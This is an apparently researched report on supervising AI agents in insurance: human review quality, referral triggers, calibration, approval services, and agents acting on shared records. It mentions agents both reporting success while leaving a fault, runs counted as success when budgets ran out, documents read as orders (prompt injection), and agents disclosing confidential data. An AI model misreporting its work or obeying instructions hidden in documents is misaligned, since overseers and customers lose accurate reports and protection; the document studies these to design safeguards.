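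A high override rate doesn't show that reviewers are catching mistakes either. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, studied judges who could overrule an algorithm when setting bail. 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and most of their overrides were no better than random. The researchers needed special methods to show this, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. Insurers have a similar difficulty, since they may never learn whether a refused claim was valid.

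**Seeded errors**, the planted mistakes that also test a reviewer's attention, measure the catch rate more directly. Planting five a day for 20 working days would give 100 cases. If reviewers caught 40 of them, the true catch rate for errors of that kind would probably be between 30% and 50%.

It is hard to choose test mistakes that resemble real ones. In *Looks Fine to Me*, the catch rate ranged from 8% on one programming task to 75% on another, so a manager could greatly raise or lower the result by choosing easier or harder errors. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests replaying near-misses from past work as well as inventing errors. The insurer first gives people enough time to establish the right answer for each past case, then tests what reviewers catch under their normal workload. If they catch 80% with plenty of time and 40% in the ordinary queue, the insurer needs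 more reviewers or fewer cases. If they catch 40% both times, extra staff won't help much, and the insurer should look at reviewers' training or the information on their screens.

In **blind second decisions**, another handler decides a random sample of cases without seeing the earlier answers. This finds errors that nobody thought to plant. By comparing the second decisions with the agent's recommendations and the reviewer's answers, the insurer can estimate how many errors the reviewer caught and how many correct recommendations she changed to wrong ones. The panel in Chile was reviewing the doctor's decisions, so it was not blind. An algorithm also chose the order of the cases, and the panel stopped when its time ran out, so its reversal rate may not hold for the cases it never reached.

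This method takes a lot of reviewers' time when errors are rare. If 12 wrong decisions get through in every 1,000, a sample of 200 would contain only two or three. A sample of 2,000 would contain about 24, enough to put the rate between roughly 0.8% and 1.8%. At half an hour a case, the four reviewers would need 1,000 hours in total, or about seven weeks. A sensible insurer might use seeded errors every month and keep a large blind sample for new products, new models and refusals that could do serious harm.

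The time a reviewer spends on each file is easy to record. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* lists it along with the number of approvals per hour. A log with one denial a second would almost prove that nobody read the files. A longer time is much weaker evidence that someone did read them, because a reviewer may have left the file open while doing something else. More elaborate monitoring does not seem to help much. *Looks Fine to Me* recorded eye movements and heart rates, and neither reliably showed whether someone would catch a defect.

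Asking reviewers how confident they are would be almost useless, because those participants were so confident when they were wrong. Their ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were slightly more useful, averaging 4.1 out of 5 when they caught a hidden defect and 3.5 when they missed one. So a reviewer who admits that she checked a file less carefully than usual may be giving useful information, provided that the insurer doesn't punish her for it.

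**Appeal reversals** are the measure customers and journalists see most often. The widely repeated claim that nH Predict has a "90% error rate" comes from the share of appealed denials that were reversed. Suppose an insurer denies 10,000 requests, 20 patients (0.2%) appeal, and 18 of them (90%) win. Any number of the other 9,980 denials might also be wrong, so the true error rate could be anywhere from about 0.2% to almost 100%.

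People who appeal are not typical. They probably have stronger cases, more at stake, or a relative with time to make phone calls. Some win because they send a document that the insurer had not seen, so the original denial may have been reasonable on the evidence it had. It is also hard to tell how much of a high reversal rate is due to the algorithm. Federal investigators found that patients won about 95% of appeals over denied stays in skilled nursing facilities, and HEALTH CARE un-covered reports nearly the same rate, 97%, for requests that naviHealth processed.

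Reversals give a better estimate of mistakes when more people appeal. In 2023, private Medicare plans denied 3.2 million requests for advance approval. Patients appealed about 12% of these denials and won more than 80% of the appeals. The plans therefore reversed at least 9.6% of all their denials, or about 300,000. At least that many denials would fail a second review, but the 88% that nobody appealed could contain few mistakes or many.

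## Does an agent know when to hand a case to a person?

An agent told to look for missing facts will refer most of the cases where it cannot find one. It is much less likely to refer a case when it has misread a fact, because a misreading can look like a complete answer. This matters for both kinds of human review, because reviewers can't correct cases they never receive, and a poor handoff can mislead them.

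### The Brigham Young experiment

*Agentic AI and Retrieval-Augmented Models in Straight-Through Underwriting* (Richardson, Meyers and colleagues, 2026) reports the most direct test so far. Four researchers at Brigham Young University had AI systems accept, reject or refer applications for a business owner's policy, a package of cover for small firms such as cafés. A language model wrote a 143-page underwriting guide for a fictional insurer, with rules for 127 types of business. The researchers then created five applications for each type, 635 in total, and a human team checked that the expected answers made sense.

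The five applications tested different situations, which the paper illustrates with a café and grocery:

- The application meets every rule. A small café sells no alcohol and shares its building with nobody risky, so the insurer should accept it.
- The application plainly breaks one rule, because 60% of the café's revenue comes from wine and beer.
- The answer depends on combining facts. A market leases 12,000 square feet and uses half for groceries, which makes 6,000, and the guide allows less than 5,000.
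- The application omits the deciding fact, but outside data contain it.
- The deciding fact is not available anywhere, so the right answer is to refer the case to a person.

The simplest design gave one model the application and a fixed extract from the guide. A second design also searched the guide for relevant passages. The third, which the researchers call agentic, divided the work among three agents.

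Agent 1 compares the application with the guide and sorts it into acceptable, unacceptable or unclear. It decides the clear cases immediately. Agent 2 takes the unclear ones and works out what is missing. It searches the guide again for a missing rule and the outside data for a missing fact about the business. If it can't find the fact, it marks the case for a person. Agent 3 checks whether the answer depends on combining facts, such as the grocery's share of the floor area, and writes out the reasoning. The case then returns to Agent 1 for another decision and goes to a person if the question is still open. The software also sends a person any case where it can't read a model's output reliably.

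These are the percentages of correct decisions with GPT-5.2, the stronger of the two models in the experiment:

| Application | One model | One model with search | Three agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meets every rule | 96.9 | 95.3 | 100.0 |
| Plainly breaks one rule | 84.3 | 83.5 | 81.9 |
| Requires combining facts | 70.1 | 66.1 | 78.0 |
| Missing fact is in outside data | 80.3 | 85.8 | 88.2 |
| Missing fact is unavailable | 56.7 | 53.5 | 84.3 |
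| All applications | 77.6 | 76.9 | 86.5 |

The three agents made 56 more correct decisions than the single model, and 35 of those were among the 127 applications where nobody could find the deciding fact. The single model accepted or rejected 55 of these applications when it should have referred them. The three agents did the same with about 20, a large improvement but still almost one in six.

The three agents made 23 errors on plain rule violations and the single model made 20, a difference small enough to be chance. Accuracy also counts all errors equally. Referring a case that should obviously be rejected wastes a few minutes of an underwriter's time, while accepting it could cost the insurer a lot of money.

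The workflow mattered more than the model. With the much weaker GPT-4o mini, the three agents were right 85.1% of the time, better than GPT-5.2 alone. Search by itself did not help, probably because a model can retrieve the right rule and still fail to detect that a fact is missing. The agentic design took 4.7 seconds per application instead of 1.6, a small difference compared with the time a person would need.

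These numbers would probably differ in a real underwriting office. The applications were synthetic. The researchers had a model write the rules for the test, and these were tidier than most insurers' rules. OpenAI has since replaced both models. Without access to the outside data, the single model still got 80% of the cases that depended on them right, which suggests that the answers were often easy to guess.

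The mix of correct answers is another problem. The correct decision was to accept 127 of the 635 applications, reject 345 and refer 163. The applications that met every rule account for all 127 acceptances, so it seems that no application with a complication should have been accepted. An agent that treated every unusual file with suspicion would do well in this test, but it might do badly with real customers, many of whom have unusual files and are good risks.

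### A newer test on claims

Newer models still make many of the errors that a referral is supposed to catch. *InsClaimBench* (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on 3,780 synthetic motor, property and health claims based on real claim materials. The best model's decision on whether to pay was correct 80.2% of the time. Four claims experts averaged 96.8% on a sample of about a tenth of the claims but, unlike the models, they had the text of the rules when making that decision.

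The models had to answer "pay" or "don't pay" and could not refer a claim to a person. The test therefore measures how often an agent would need help, but not whether it would ask for it. A model that would get 20% of claims wrong would be very useful if it referred all of those claims to a person, but not if it referred none of them.

GPT-5.6 Sol judged 95.5% of individual rules correctly, but it got every rule right in only 36.9% of claims. In another 48.2% of claims, it made at least one mistake about a rule and still reached the right decision on payment. An insurer that checks only final decisions would count those claims as successes, but the same mistake could change the outcome of a later claim.

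All six models did worst at deciding what happened and what caused the loss, with accuracy between 70% and 76%. An insurer could set a fixed rule that refers every claim with a disputed cause to a person, whatever the agent concludes. A fixed rule is one of several ways to trigger a referral.

### What should trigger a referral

| Trigger | The agent refers a case when | Example of an error that gets through |
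|---|---|---|
| Missing facts | A required fact or document is absent | The medical report is on file but concerns an earlier injury |
| Fixed rules | The case meets a stated condition, such as a payment over $500 | The agent reads a $4,800 invoice as $480 |
| The model's confidence | Its confidence is below a set level | The model is sure about the wrong exclusion |
| Disagreement | Repeated runs or different agents reach different answers | Every run makes the same mistake |
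| Calibrated confidence | Its score is below a level that the insurer tested on past cases | The claim is unlike anything in those past cases |

Searching for missing facts worked fairly well in the Brigham Young experiment, but it requires someone to know which facts a decision needs. Underwriters can list most of the facts they need to insure a café, but in a disputed injury claim the most important document may be one that nobody at the insurer has heard of.

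Fixed rules are the most dependable trigger once the software has the right facts. In *Governing the Edge*, Singh and Bhowmick (2026) tested a prototype on 20 synthetic commercial insurance applications. One came from a courier firm whose main driver had a drink-driving offence, a reckless-driving offence and an at-fault accident within three years. A single Claude Sonnet prompt missed the violations, which were in the free text, and quoted a premium of $5,200. In the prototype, a language model extracted the number of violations, and a few lines of ordinary code then stopped the application because there were two or more.

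The prototype's fixed rules stopped all six applications they should have, but the prototype referred only two of the four cases it should have referred for low confidence. These numbers are very small, and the prototype relied on a small model, Gemma 2, for much of its judgment. The fixed rules can also fail if Gemma gives them the wrong facts. If it had extracted only one of an applicant's three violations, the code would have let the application through.

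An agent can use the model's own confidence to decide when to refer a case, which requires no list of rules or facts. But the confidence a model states tends to be too high, as *LoMASA* (2026), a paper on AI agents that prepare sales quotes, notes in its review of earlier work. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju inferred eight models' confidence from how often each chose to refer a decision. The models overestimated their accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case.

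A model can estimate its average accuracy well but misjudge its accuracy on particular groups of cases. GPT-5 mini estimated its average accuracy at 80%, close to the true figure of 78%, but its estimate was 38 points too low on one group of loan applications and 27 points too high on one group of online comments. An insurer that checked only the average would miss such errors, and the model would refer many easy cases to people and complete many hard ones itself.

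Better instructions help somewhat. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju told GPT-5 mini that an error cost four times as much as a referral and let it reason for longer, it chose correctly between acting and referring 87% of the time, up from 65%. But these instructions again included an accuracy figure, which nobody can supply for a disputed back injury.

Running an agent several times and comparing its answers can expose some errors. In *Benchmarking Agents in Insurance Underwriting Environments*, Dsouza, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 300 underwriting tasks for a fictional insurer. Scores for GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 were roughly 20% lower when a model had to get a task right four times in a row to receive credit. Some of their errors must therefore appear in only some runs, so comparing answers would reveal them.

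Other errors probably repeat from run to run. On one type of task, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano recommended products in 58–66% of cases that the insurer did not sell. All were common insurance products that the models had most likely learned about in training. Claude Haiku 4.5 was nearly always right when the correct answer was what an outsider would expect, but only 66% right when the company's own rules made the answer most surprising. If this holds for newer models, an insurer should worry most about clauses where its policies differ from the rest of the market. Every run could apply the usual meaning of such a clause, and the insurer could mistake their agreement for evidence that the answer is right.

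A critic, a second agent that looks for faults in the first one's work, is a more thorough version of the same idea. In *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique*, the system would have accepted 18 bad risks in 500 cases without a critic and 5 with one. The system sends a case to a person when the two agents cannot agree on an answer. Both agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they may well have shared some blind spots. A critic based on a different model would probably share fewer.

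### Calibration and the confident error

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches the actual success rate, so an agent is right in 90% of the cases where its score is 90%. The model can state this score itself, or software can compute it from the probabilities the model assigned to its possible answers. These raw computed scores tend to be higher for correct answers. But *Think Short, Defer Smart, Act, and Repeat* (2026), which studies small agents that pass hard tasks to larger models, points out that a company needs to calibrate them before relying on them for any guarantee.

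Suppose an insurer tests an agent on 1,000 closed claims for which it knows the right answers. The agent reports at least 95% confidence on 600 of them but gets 48 of those wrong, so its accuracy on them is 92%. The insurer wants no more than 2% of automated decisions to be wrong, so it tries a stricter threshold. The agent reports at least 99% confidence on 300 claims and gets 6 of them wrong, which is 2%. The insurer could let the agent decide similar claims when it reports at least 99% confidence, and refer the rest to a person.

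*LoMASA* uses this general approach, with thresholds chosen to meet a target error rate and a person as the last stage. An insurer would need some margin, because 6 errors in 300 claims could come from a true error rate of about 4%. It would also have to repeat the test whenever the model, the policy wording or the mix of claims changes. A threshold set using claims from ordinary months might fail after a hurricane, when claims look different.

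The agent is almost certain of its six remaining wrong decisions, so no threshold on this score can catch them without also referring many of the 294 correct ones. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* uses theory and simulations and finds that better calibration reduces the harm from bad referrals more than cleverer routing does. It also identifies confidently wrong predictions as the main limit on how well any such system can work.

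No single trigger catches every confident error, so an insurer should combine several. Fixed rules can send every serious refusal to a person, however confident the agent is. Referring cases with missing facts or disagreement can catch some of the remaining errors, and random checks can reveal those that the other triggers miss. Calibrated confidence is then useful mainly for deciding how many routine cases an agent may complete.

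### Approval outside the agent

A referral protects a customer only if the agent stops. If the instruction to stop is part of the agent's own program, every team that builds an agent has to write it again, and some will write it badly. Cheng and Cheng propose a separate service that handles approvals for all of a company's agents. In this service, the company sets when a person must get involved, who that person is, what she may do, and where she receives the request, for example by email or in a claims system.

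The agent sends the service a request that describes the proposed action, the state of the case, the agent's confidence and any limits that apply. The service checks the request against the company's conditions. It then either returns an automatic decision or sends the request to a suitable person, who can approve, reject or defer the action.

The agent can get the decision by polling, which means repeatedly checking whether the service has one yet, or by callback, which means giving the service an address to send it to. A callback avoids the repeated checks, but polling also works inside a network that blocks incoming messages. The response records whether a person or software made the decision, so an insurer that claims to have "a human in the loop" could count how often a person made it.

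This design is sensible, but Cheng and Cheng present no test results. It also relies on the agent to call the service, and the agent may supply the facts and even the criteria for the decision. If the agent reports a $4,800 payment as $480, the service may approve the payment automatically. The service should therefore fetch the amount from the system of record, which the design allows. The payment system should also refuse any payment that lacks a matching approval, so that an agent cannot get a payment through by skipping the request.

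AWS, Amazon's cloud business, sells tools for enforcing such rules. Its *Human-in-the-loop claims processing with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives an example for SNAP, the American food-assistance programme. One rule lets an agent renew a household's benefit if its income has not changed and the agent's confidence is at least 0.92. Another forbids the agent to approve any case where income has changed, and a prohibition always overrides a permission. Both rules operate outside the agent, but the prohibition works only if an earlier step has detected the change in income, and a confidence of 0.92 means little until somebody has calibrated it.

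### Waiting for an answer

A person may take a week to decide, and a language model does not remember the case between runs. Before the agent pauses, the software has to save what the agent has found, which documents it used, what it proposed and what it is waiting for. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (Macedo, 2026) recommends keeping this record in files outside the conversation. It also recommends that every run end in a named state: success, nothing to do, blocked, stalled or exhausted (out of budget). Under this scheme, an error or an exhausted budget never counts as success.

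Macedo writes about programming, but the distinction is just as useful in a claims office. Suppose an agent runs out of time while looking for a medical report. If the software records the task as finished, the claim may disappear from everyone's to-do list. If it records the claim as blocked and names the missing report, someone can follow up on it.

The request may go unanswered, and Cheng and Cheng include no rule for this. An agent that uses polling could keep asking forever. An insurer needs to set a deadline, send a reminder before it, pass the request to a second person if the first does not respond, and decide what happens if neither responds.

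A reviewer's silence should never count as consent to an adverse decision, or an understaffed office could refuse claims by ignoring them. The safest default when no one responds depends on the case. An insurer might pay a small claim automatically after two days. For a factory, it should withhold cover and tell the applicant clearly that none is in force. For someone already receiving a disability benefit, the best default is usually to keep paying, since missing a month's income would hurt the person more than an overpayment would hurt the insurer.

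Approvals should also expire when the file changes. If a handler approves a refusal on Monday and a new medical report arrives on Tuesday, the agent should not send the letter on Wednesday. The simplest protection is to make each approval valid only for one action and one version of the file. Checking the approval just before the agent acts would prevent the most obvious mistake, though changes to shared records also cause wider problems.

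### What the reviewer receives, and how the case returns

In *Agentic AI for Commercial Insurance Underwriting with Adversarial Self-Critique*, the agent outputs a recommendation, supporting facts with their sources, and a list of unresolved problems. Singh and Bhowmick's prototype sends the underwriter the reason for the referral, the rule involved, a risk profile, the agents' explanations, a log, and a recommended action. Both are much better than a score and two buttons, but neither includes a deadline.

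The courier firm's case shows why a reviewer also needs options besides the one the agent recommends. The prototype recommended declining the application, but its own compliance check had flagged the driver for exclusion, which suggests that the insurer could cover the firm if someone else drove. An underwriter in a hurry might never consider this if the only choice on her screen is whether to decline.

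The reviewer's answer has to reach the agent in a form it can use. An approval lets the agent carry out exactly the action she approved. A rejection needs a reason, and a deferral needs a date or an event, such as the arrival of a report. If she corrects a fact, the agent has to reconsider everything that depended on it.

That last step may be less reliable than it sounds. *InsClaimBench* included pairs of claims that differed in only a few facts. When the change should have altered a conclusion about, say, the cause of the loss, models that had judged the first version correctly misjudged the second in 29–40% of cases. The models saw each version separately, so this did not test how they respond to corrections. Still, an insurer shouldn't assume that correcting one fact will correct the payment. The software could show the reviewer which conclusions changed after her correction and which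 did not.

### One disability claim, handed over badly and well

Daniel is an invented claimant, a warehouse worker who hurt his back and receives $2,500 a month from a disability policy. For the first two years, the policy pays if he can't do his own job, and after that only if he can't do any suitable job. In early June, an agent reviews whether his payments should continue past the end of the month. On a form from March, his doctor ticked "may manage light work" and mentioned an appointment with a spine specialist, whose report is not on file.

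In the bad version, the agent takes the tick as proof that Daniel can work. Its confidence is 96%, so the confidence threshold does not trigger a referral. The insurer has a fixed rule that a person must approve every stopped benefit, so the case goes to a general queue. A handler notices the mention of a specialist, clicks "reject" and writes "get the report". The software passes on the rejection without her comment. The agent starts again from the same form and makes the same recommendation the next day. A different handler, who cannot see the earlier rejection, approves the recommendation in two minutes. Daniel finds out when his July payment does not arrive.

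In the good version, the insurer's checklist requires a specialist's report whenever the file mentions a specialist. The agent searches the mailbox, writes to the clinic and waits five working days. When it gets no reply, it marks the claim as blocked, and the approval service sends it to a handler who specialises in disability claims.

| | Bad handoff | Good handoff |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | "Approval required" | The specialist's report is missing, and it could decide the case |
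| Facts and sources | "Claimant can do light work" | The doctor's form, open at the relevant page, and the policy clause |
| Gaps | None listed | The report, with a record of the search and the letter to the clinic |
| Options | Approve or reject | Keep paying and wait, arrange a new assessment, phone Daniel, or stop the benefit |
| Deadline | None | 20 June, then a supervisor; the July payment goes out if nobody answers |

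The handler phones Daniel. He tells her that he tried a desk job in April and left after three days because he could not sit for long. He also gives her the specialist's direct number. She defers the decision until the report arrives and keeps the payments going.

The report reaches the insurer on 8 July, and the agent resumes from its saved record. It reads the whole file again, including the handler's note of the call. The specialist writes that Daniel can sit for about 20 minutes at a time. The agent drafts a recommendation to continue the benefit and notes that it has changed its conclusion about light work. The case returns to the same handler, who agrees and sets another review for the following year. The agent records her decision and schedules the payments.

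This version takes perhaps an hour of the handler's time, and the insurer pays $2,500 in July before it knows whether Daniel qualifies. If the report had shown that he could do a desk job, the insurer would have paid for a month it did not owe, but it would have had much better grounds for stopping payment.

The good handoff also depends on one line in the doctor's form that mentions a specialist. Without that line, the checklist would not have required a report, and the agent would have sent the handler a file that looked complete. She would have learned about the desk job and the specialist only if she had phoned Daniel anyway.

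## What goes wrong when agents act on shared company data

Daniel's disability claim involved one agent and one file. At an insurer, the billing department, the claims office, the customer and several agents may all change the same records in a normal afternoon. An agent can then follow its rules, refer the right cases and still do harm, because the data it read was out of date or was only another agent's guess.

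### A record that changes while the agent works

An agent reads a record, decides what to do, and then acts. Ordinary software does this in milliseconds, but a language model can take seconds or minutes. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that other agents may change the record several times during that time. The agent then acts on a stale read, meaning information that was right when the agent read it but is now wrong.

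Suppose a payment agent reads a pensioner's bank details at 9:00. At 9:01 she phones to report that a thief controls the account, and a member of staff enters a new one. At 9:02 the agent sends her pension to the old account. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the old account number stays in the text the model is working from unless the software makes the agent read the record again or notifies it of the change.

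Two agents can also erase each other's work. For example, one might add a medical report to a claim file while the other corrects the address. If each saves the whole file, the second save erases the first agent's change, and neither agent gets an error message. Engineers call this a lost update. Khan (2026), in *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies*, reproduced one in deer-flow, a widely used agent application from ByteDance.

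Lyu and colleagues recorded a less obvious failure on a group of live servers. One agent had to find and repair every service that was running a faulty version. Another had to make a test copy of one of those services. The first agent listed the services before the copy existed, and the second made its copy before the original was repaired. Both reported success, but the copy still contained the fault and was due to receive customers' traffic at the next release. If the agents had worked one after the other, in either order, the copy would have been sound. Lyu and colleagues' test of correctness is whether the outcome matches what the same agents would have produced working one at a time, in some order.

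An insurer could have the same problem if one agent was correcting a wrong exclusion in every flood policy while another drafted a renewal from a policy the first had not yet corrected.

The simplest control is to check, just before saving a change, that the record is still the version the agent read. Each record has a version number, and if the agent read version 12 but the record is now at version 13, the database rejects the change. This prevents the fault that *S-Bus* (2026) defines as two agents reading the same version and both saving changes to it, with no rereading after the first save. The same check before a payment would have caught the change to the pensioner's bank details.

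Checking has a cost, because the agent may have to redo minutes of work. Lyu and colleagues tested several methods on ten tasks in which agents were likely to get in each other's way:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| No coordination | Fast, but right in only 13% of trials |
| Lock each record until the agent finishes | 1.04 times as fast as one agent at a time, with frequent deadlocks |
| Start again after any conflict | Slower than one at a time (0.93), at 1.83 times the model cost |
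| Tell the agent what changed and let it repair its work | 1.4 times as fast, with correctness within 5% of one at a time |

The last method is their own. It relies on the model to judge whether a change matters, and a cheap model got this wrong in 5% of trials. Checking before saving added much less overhead in Khan's test, about 8% more tokens (the units of text a model processes) on one workload. The overhead probably depends mostly on how often agents' changes conflict.

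Insurers have an easier option than most of these test systems did. Agents working for different customers seldom need to change the same record, so an insurer could run one agent at a time for each customer and still serve thousands of customers at once. It would need another way to protect records shared across customers, such as price tables and limits on total exposure.

Checking records when the agent writes a change doesn't help if a record was already wrong, for example because a customer moved and told nobody. The check also covers only the records that the software has identified as ones the agent relied on.

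### A loan and a withdrawal from the same $50,000

Ruth, a hypothetical member of a retirement plan, has a balance of $50,000. Her plan lets members borrow up to half their balance and withdraw whatever they have not borrowed. She needs money for a house and applies for a loan and a withdrawal on the same morning.

| Time | What happens | Balance on record | Total promised or paid |
|---|---|---|---|
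| 10:00:00 | The loan agent reads the balance | $50,000 | $0 |
| 10:00:05 | The withdrawal agent reads the balance and finds no loans | $50,000 | $0 |
| 10:00:40 | The loan agent approves $25,000, to go out tomorrow | $50,000 | $25,000 |
| 10:01:10 | The withdrawal agent pays $40,000 | $10,000 | $65,000 |

Each agent stayed within its own limit, but together they committed $15,000 more than Ruth has. If the loan had come first, she could have withdrawn only $25,000. If the withdrawal had come first, she would have had $10,000 left and could have borrowed only $5,000.

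Rereading the balance just before the payment would not have helped, because it was still $50,000. The loan agent had recorded its approval in the loan register, but no money had moved. Khan describes this as a familiar database problem in a new setting. Even if the data was consistent when the agent read it, the software has to confirm that all of it is still true when the agent acts. Checking the loan register as well as the balance would have stopped the withdrawal.

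Giving each agent its own records to change would not have helped either. The loan agent changed only loans and the withdrawal agent changed only withdrawals, but each relied on information that the other was about to make out of date. Lyu and colleagues make the same point about their server example, where the agents also never changed the same thing.

A better control is to reserve the money. The plan keeps an available balance, calculated as

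available balance = balance − amounts on hold

Approving the loan places $25,000 on hold, so the withdrawal agent then finds only $25,000 available. The database has to check the available balance and place the hold in one indivisible step. If these were separate steps, both agents could still check the balance before either placed a hold, though this could happen only within milliseconds instead of a minute.

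A hold won't prevent every problem with Ruth's plan. If her $50,000 is in funds that fall by 10% before the plan sells them, the $25,000 on hold for her loan and an approved $25,000 withdrawal add up to $5,000 more than she has. An outside administrator who pays from a different system may never see the hold. If Ruth abandons the loan and nobody releases the money, she can't reach half her savings, so holds need an expiry date. Somebody should also ask Ruth which transaction she would prefer, because the software can't determine that.

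Underwriting agents can break a shared limit in the same way. Two agents might each have authority to bind $10 million of flood cover in a town where the insurer wants no more than $15 million in total. *Multi-Agent AI Architecture for Regulated Insurers* (Kurz, 2025), a theoretical design, sets a limit C on the whole firm's expected losses and a limit Cᵢ on each unit's. Keeping every unit within its limit guarantees that the firm stays within C only if the unit limits add up to no more than C.

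That arithmetic works for expected losses but not for rare, large ones, which Kurz also limits for the firm as a whole. Suppose the firm requires the chance of losing $10 million in a year to stay below 5%. Two units each have a 4% chance of such a loss, independently of each other, so each is within the limit. The chance that at least one has the loss is 1 − 0.96², or 7.8%, which exceeds the firm's 5% limit. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), which discusses where AI systems need human judgment, concludes more generally that checking each component cannot replace checking the whole system.

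### A fund limit that the model cannot change

*A Reference Architecture for Integrating Agentic AI into Enterprise Software* (Yu, Rabhi and colleagues, 2026) describes a prototype that keeps such a check outside the model's control. The agent answers questions about the carbon emissions of an investment portfolio and submits trades. The fund's mandate, a set of rules about what it may hold, limits carbon emissions relative to revenue, exposure to heavy emitters, and the size of any one holding. A pension fund could easily have a similar mandate.

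The language model chooses only the next step, such as looking up a definition or calculating a figure. Ordinary software does the calculation and compares the trade with the mandate. The model cannot supply the holdings or the emissions figures for this check, and nobody can change the mandate by rewording a request.

When someone submits a trade, the software runs the check again and clears the trade if it meets the limits. If the trade would break a limit and the user asks for an exception, the software holds it until a second person approves. In the researchers' tests, the software refused approval from the portfolio manager and from a person who had the authority to approve exceptions but had submitted the trade herself. It accepted approval from a compliance officer. When an action happens later than the request, the architecture calls for checking the person's authority again at that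 point, since she may have changed jobs.

The software also requires every number in the agent's final answer to appear in the user's request or in a tool result. Across 21 runs, it sent back four drafts containing figures the model had worked out itself. This simple check protects against invented numbers, but it would not catch a number copied correctly from an out-of-date record.

Fixed checks also depend on complete data. In one question, revenue was missing for a company that made up 20% of the portfolio. The software calculated the result from the other 80% and disclosed the gap in its answer. An analyst can allow for the gap, but an automatic check based on the partial figure might clear a trade that breaks the limit if the company is a heavy emitter.

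The prototype had no connection to a trading system, so it recorded cleared trades without carrying them out. It also had only one agent, so the researchers did not test two agents submitting trades at once. Two such trades might each fit the mandate but together break it, unless the software counted trades it had cleared but not completed. Counting those trades would need the same kind of reservation as Ruth's loan.

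### How one guess becomes two sources

A pipe bursts in the home of Owen, another invented customer. The claims agent cannot find his March premium and writes "possible lapse" in the notes. A second agent, which checks coverage, reads the note, changes the policy's status to "lapsed" and drafts a refusal. The reviewer sees that the claims agent's note and the status in the system of record match, so she approves the refusal. Owen had paid on 1 March, but somebody recorded the payment under a mistyped policy number.

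The reviewer was not careless. Two sources that agree are normally much better evidence than one. Suppose that a source of this kind is right 70% of the time, and that a lapse is as likely as not before she looks at either. Two independent sources that both report a lapse would be wrong in

0.3² ÷ (0.3² + 0.7²) ≈ 16% of cases

But the second agent copied the first, so the chance of error is still 30%. If a third agent repeated "lapsed" in a draft letter, the chance of error would appear to fall to about 7%, although there was no new evidence.

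*The Ineliminable Anchor* notes that an unchecked error can spread from one agent to the next because each agent's output becomes another's input. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a series of agents estimating a probability, in which the later agents gave a confident figure without checking whether the earlier evidence had any substance. In another case, pressure from other agents to agree suppressed a correct minority view, so asking agents to criticise each other doesn't always solve the problem. These are individual case studies, so they don't measure how often either problem occurs.

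An insurer can reduce the risk by labelling inferences. The claims agent would record what it found ("no March premium in the payments file") separately from what it inferred ("possible lapse"). A fixed rule would let only the billing system change a policy to "lapsed". The reviewer's screen would show that both entries came from the same missing payment, so she could see that she had only one source and that a phone call to billing might settle the question.

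Labels also help when a guess turns out to be wrong, because someone can reopen every decision that used it if the software keeps track of them. Khan tested software of this kind by having a supervising agent withdraw a plan that other agents were relying on. In all 120 sessions where this happened, the software prevented the withdrawn plan from corrupting later work, while the same sessions without the software went wrong. This is encouraging for work that is still inside the company's systems, but tracking does not help if Owen has already received his refusal and borrowed money for the repair.

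If an agent misreads the payments file and records the mistake as something it found, a label won't correct the error. A model may also ignore the label when it summarises the file, so the rule about changing the policy's status belongs in ordinary code.

The guess may still have effects after the claim is closed. *The Ineliminable Anchor* points out that a system's predictions can change the data it later receives. If the insurer trains its fraud model on old files, Owen's refused claim may become an example of a suspicious one, and by then probably nobody will remember that the evidence was a missing payment.

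### Whose permissions the agent uses

A temporary worker in an insurer's call centre is allowed to see customers' addresses but not their medical records. She asks an AI agent why a claim is late. The agent can read those records because it also serves the medical team, and it tells her the claimant is being treated for depression. Security engineers call such an agent a "confused deputy", a program that uses its own broad permissions on behalf of someone with narrower ones.

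Insurance Thought Leadership's opinion article *Agentic AI Is a Structural Shift* attributes this kind of risk more to permissions than to the model's intelligence: "The problem is that the connected system is too open." The article reports no incidents, but its explanation fits the example, since a better model would have found the medical record just as easily.

With per-request permissions, the worker's identity and rights accompany her question at every step, so the medical database refuses the agent for the same reason it would refuse her. Yu and colleagues tested this with a user who could enter the system but had no right to run calculations, and the calculation service rejected the request. Kurz's design also bases people's access to data on their roles.

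Checking permissions on each request does not stop a nurse on the medical team from opening a neighbour's file, because she is allowed to read such files. Overnight jobs are also difficult, because no person makes the request. The company has to decide what data each job needs and give it access to only that data, which takes more effort than creating one account with broad access for all of them.

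A language model may also treat words in a customer's invoice or letter as an order instead of as evidence, because it receives both its instructions and the documents it reads as text and cannot always tell them apart. Yu and colleagues' architecture treats documents and tool results as untrusted and leaves the authority to act with software outside the model. This limits the damage, but a misleading document can still distort a summary or lead an agent to make a payment that is within its limits.

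An agent can also put one customer's data into another customer's case by mistake. A father and son may have the same name and address. If an agent searches by name, it may attach the father's heart report to the son's life insurance application, and the underwriter may then charge the son more. An agent that remembers earlier work could also carry details from one customer's case into the next.

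The remedy is to tie each task to one customer number, have the database return only that customer's records, and clear the agent's working memory afterwards. Yu and colleagues' prototype similarly lets the model act only on the fund, holdings and years in the request, and looks up its definitions afresh each time. Restricting the agent to one customer's records cannot help if somebody has scanned the father's report into the son's file, or if a joint policy is supposed to contain both people's data.

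Salesforce, which sells software for managing customer records, tested whether instructing agents to keep data confidential is enough to protect it. For *CRMArena-Pro*, Huang, Prabhakar and colleagues (2025) created two fictional companies with about 29,000 and 55,000 records, and wrote 4,280 queries for agents to handle. Most covered 19 kinds of sales and service work. The others asked for information that the agent should refuse to give, such as another customer's order details or an unpublished pricing strategy.

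The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, completed 58% of the ordinary tasks at the company that sold to consumers when it received all the details at once. When it had to ask a simulated user for missing details, it completed at most 35% at either company. The researchers examined 20 failed conversations, and in nine of them the agent had not collected all the information it needed.

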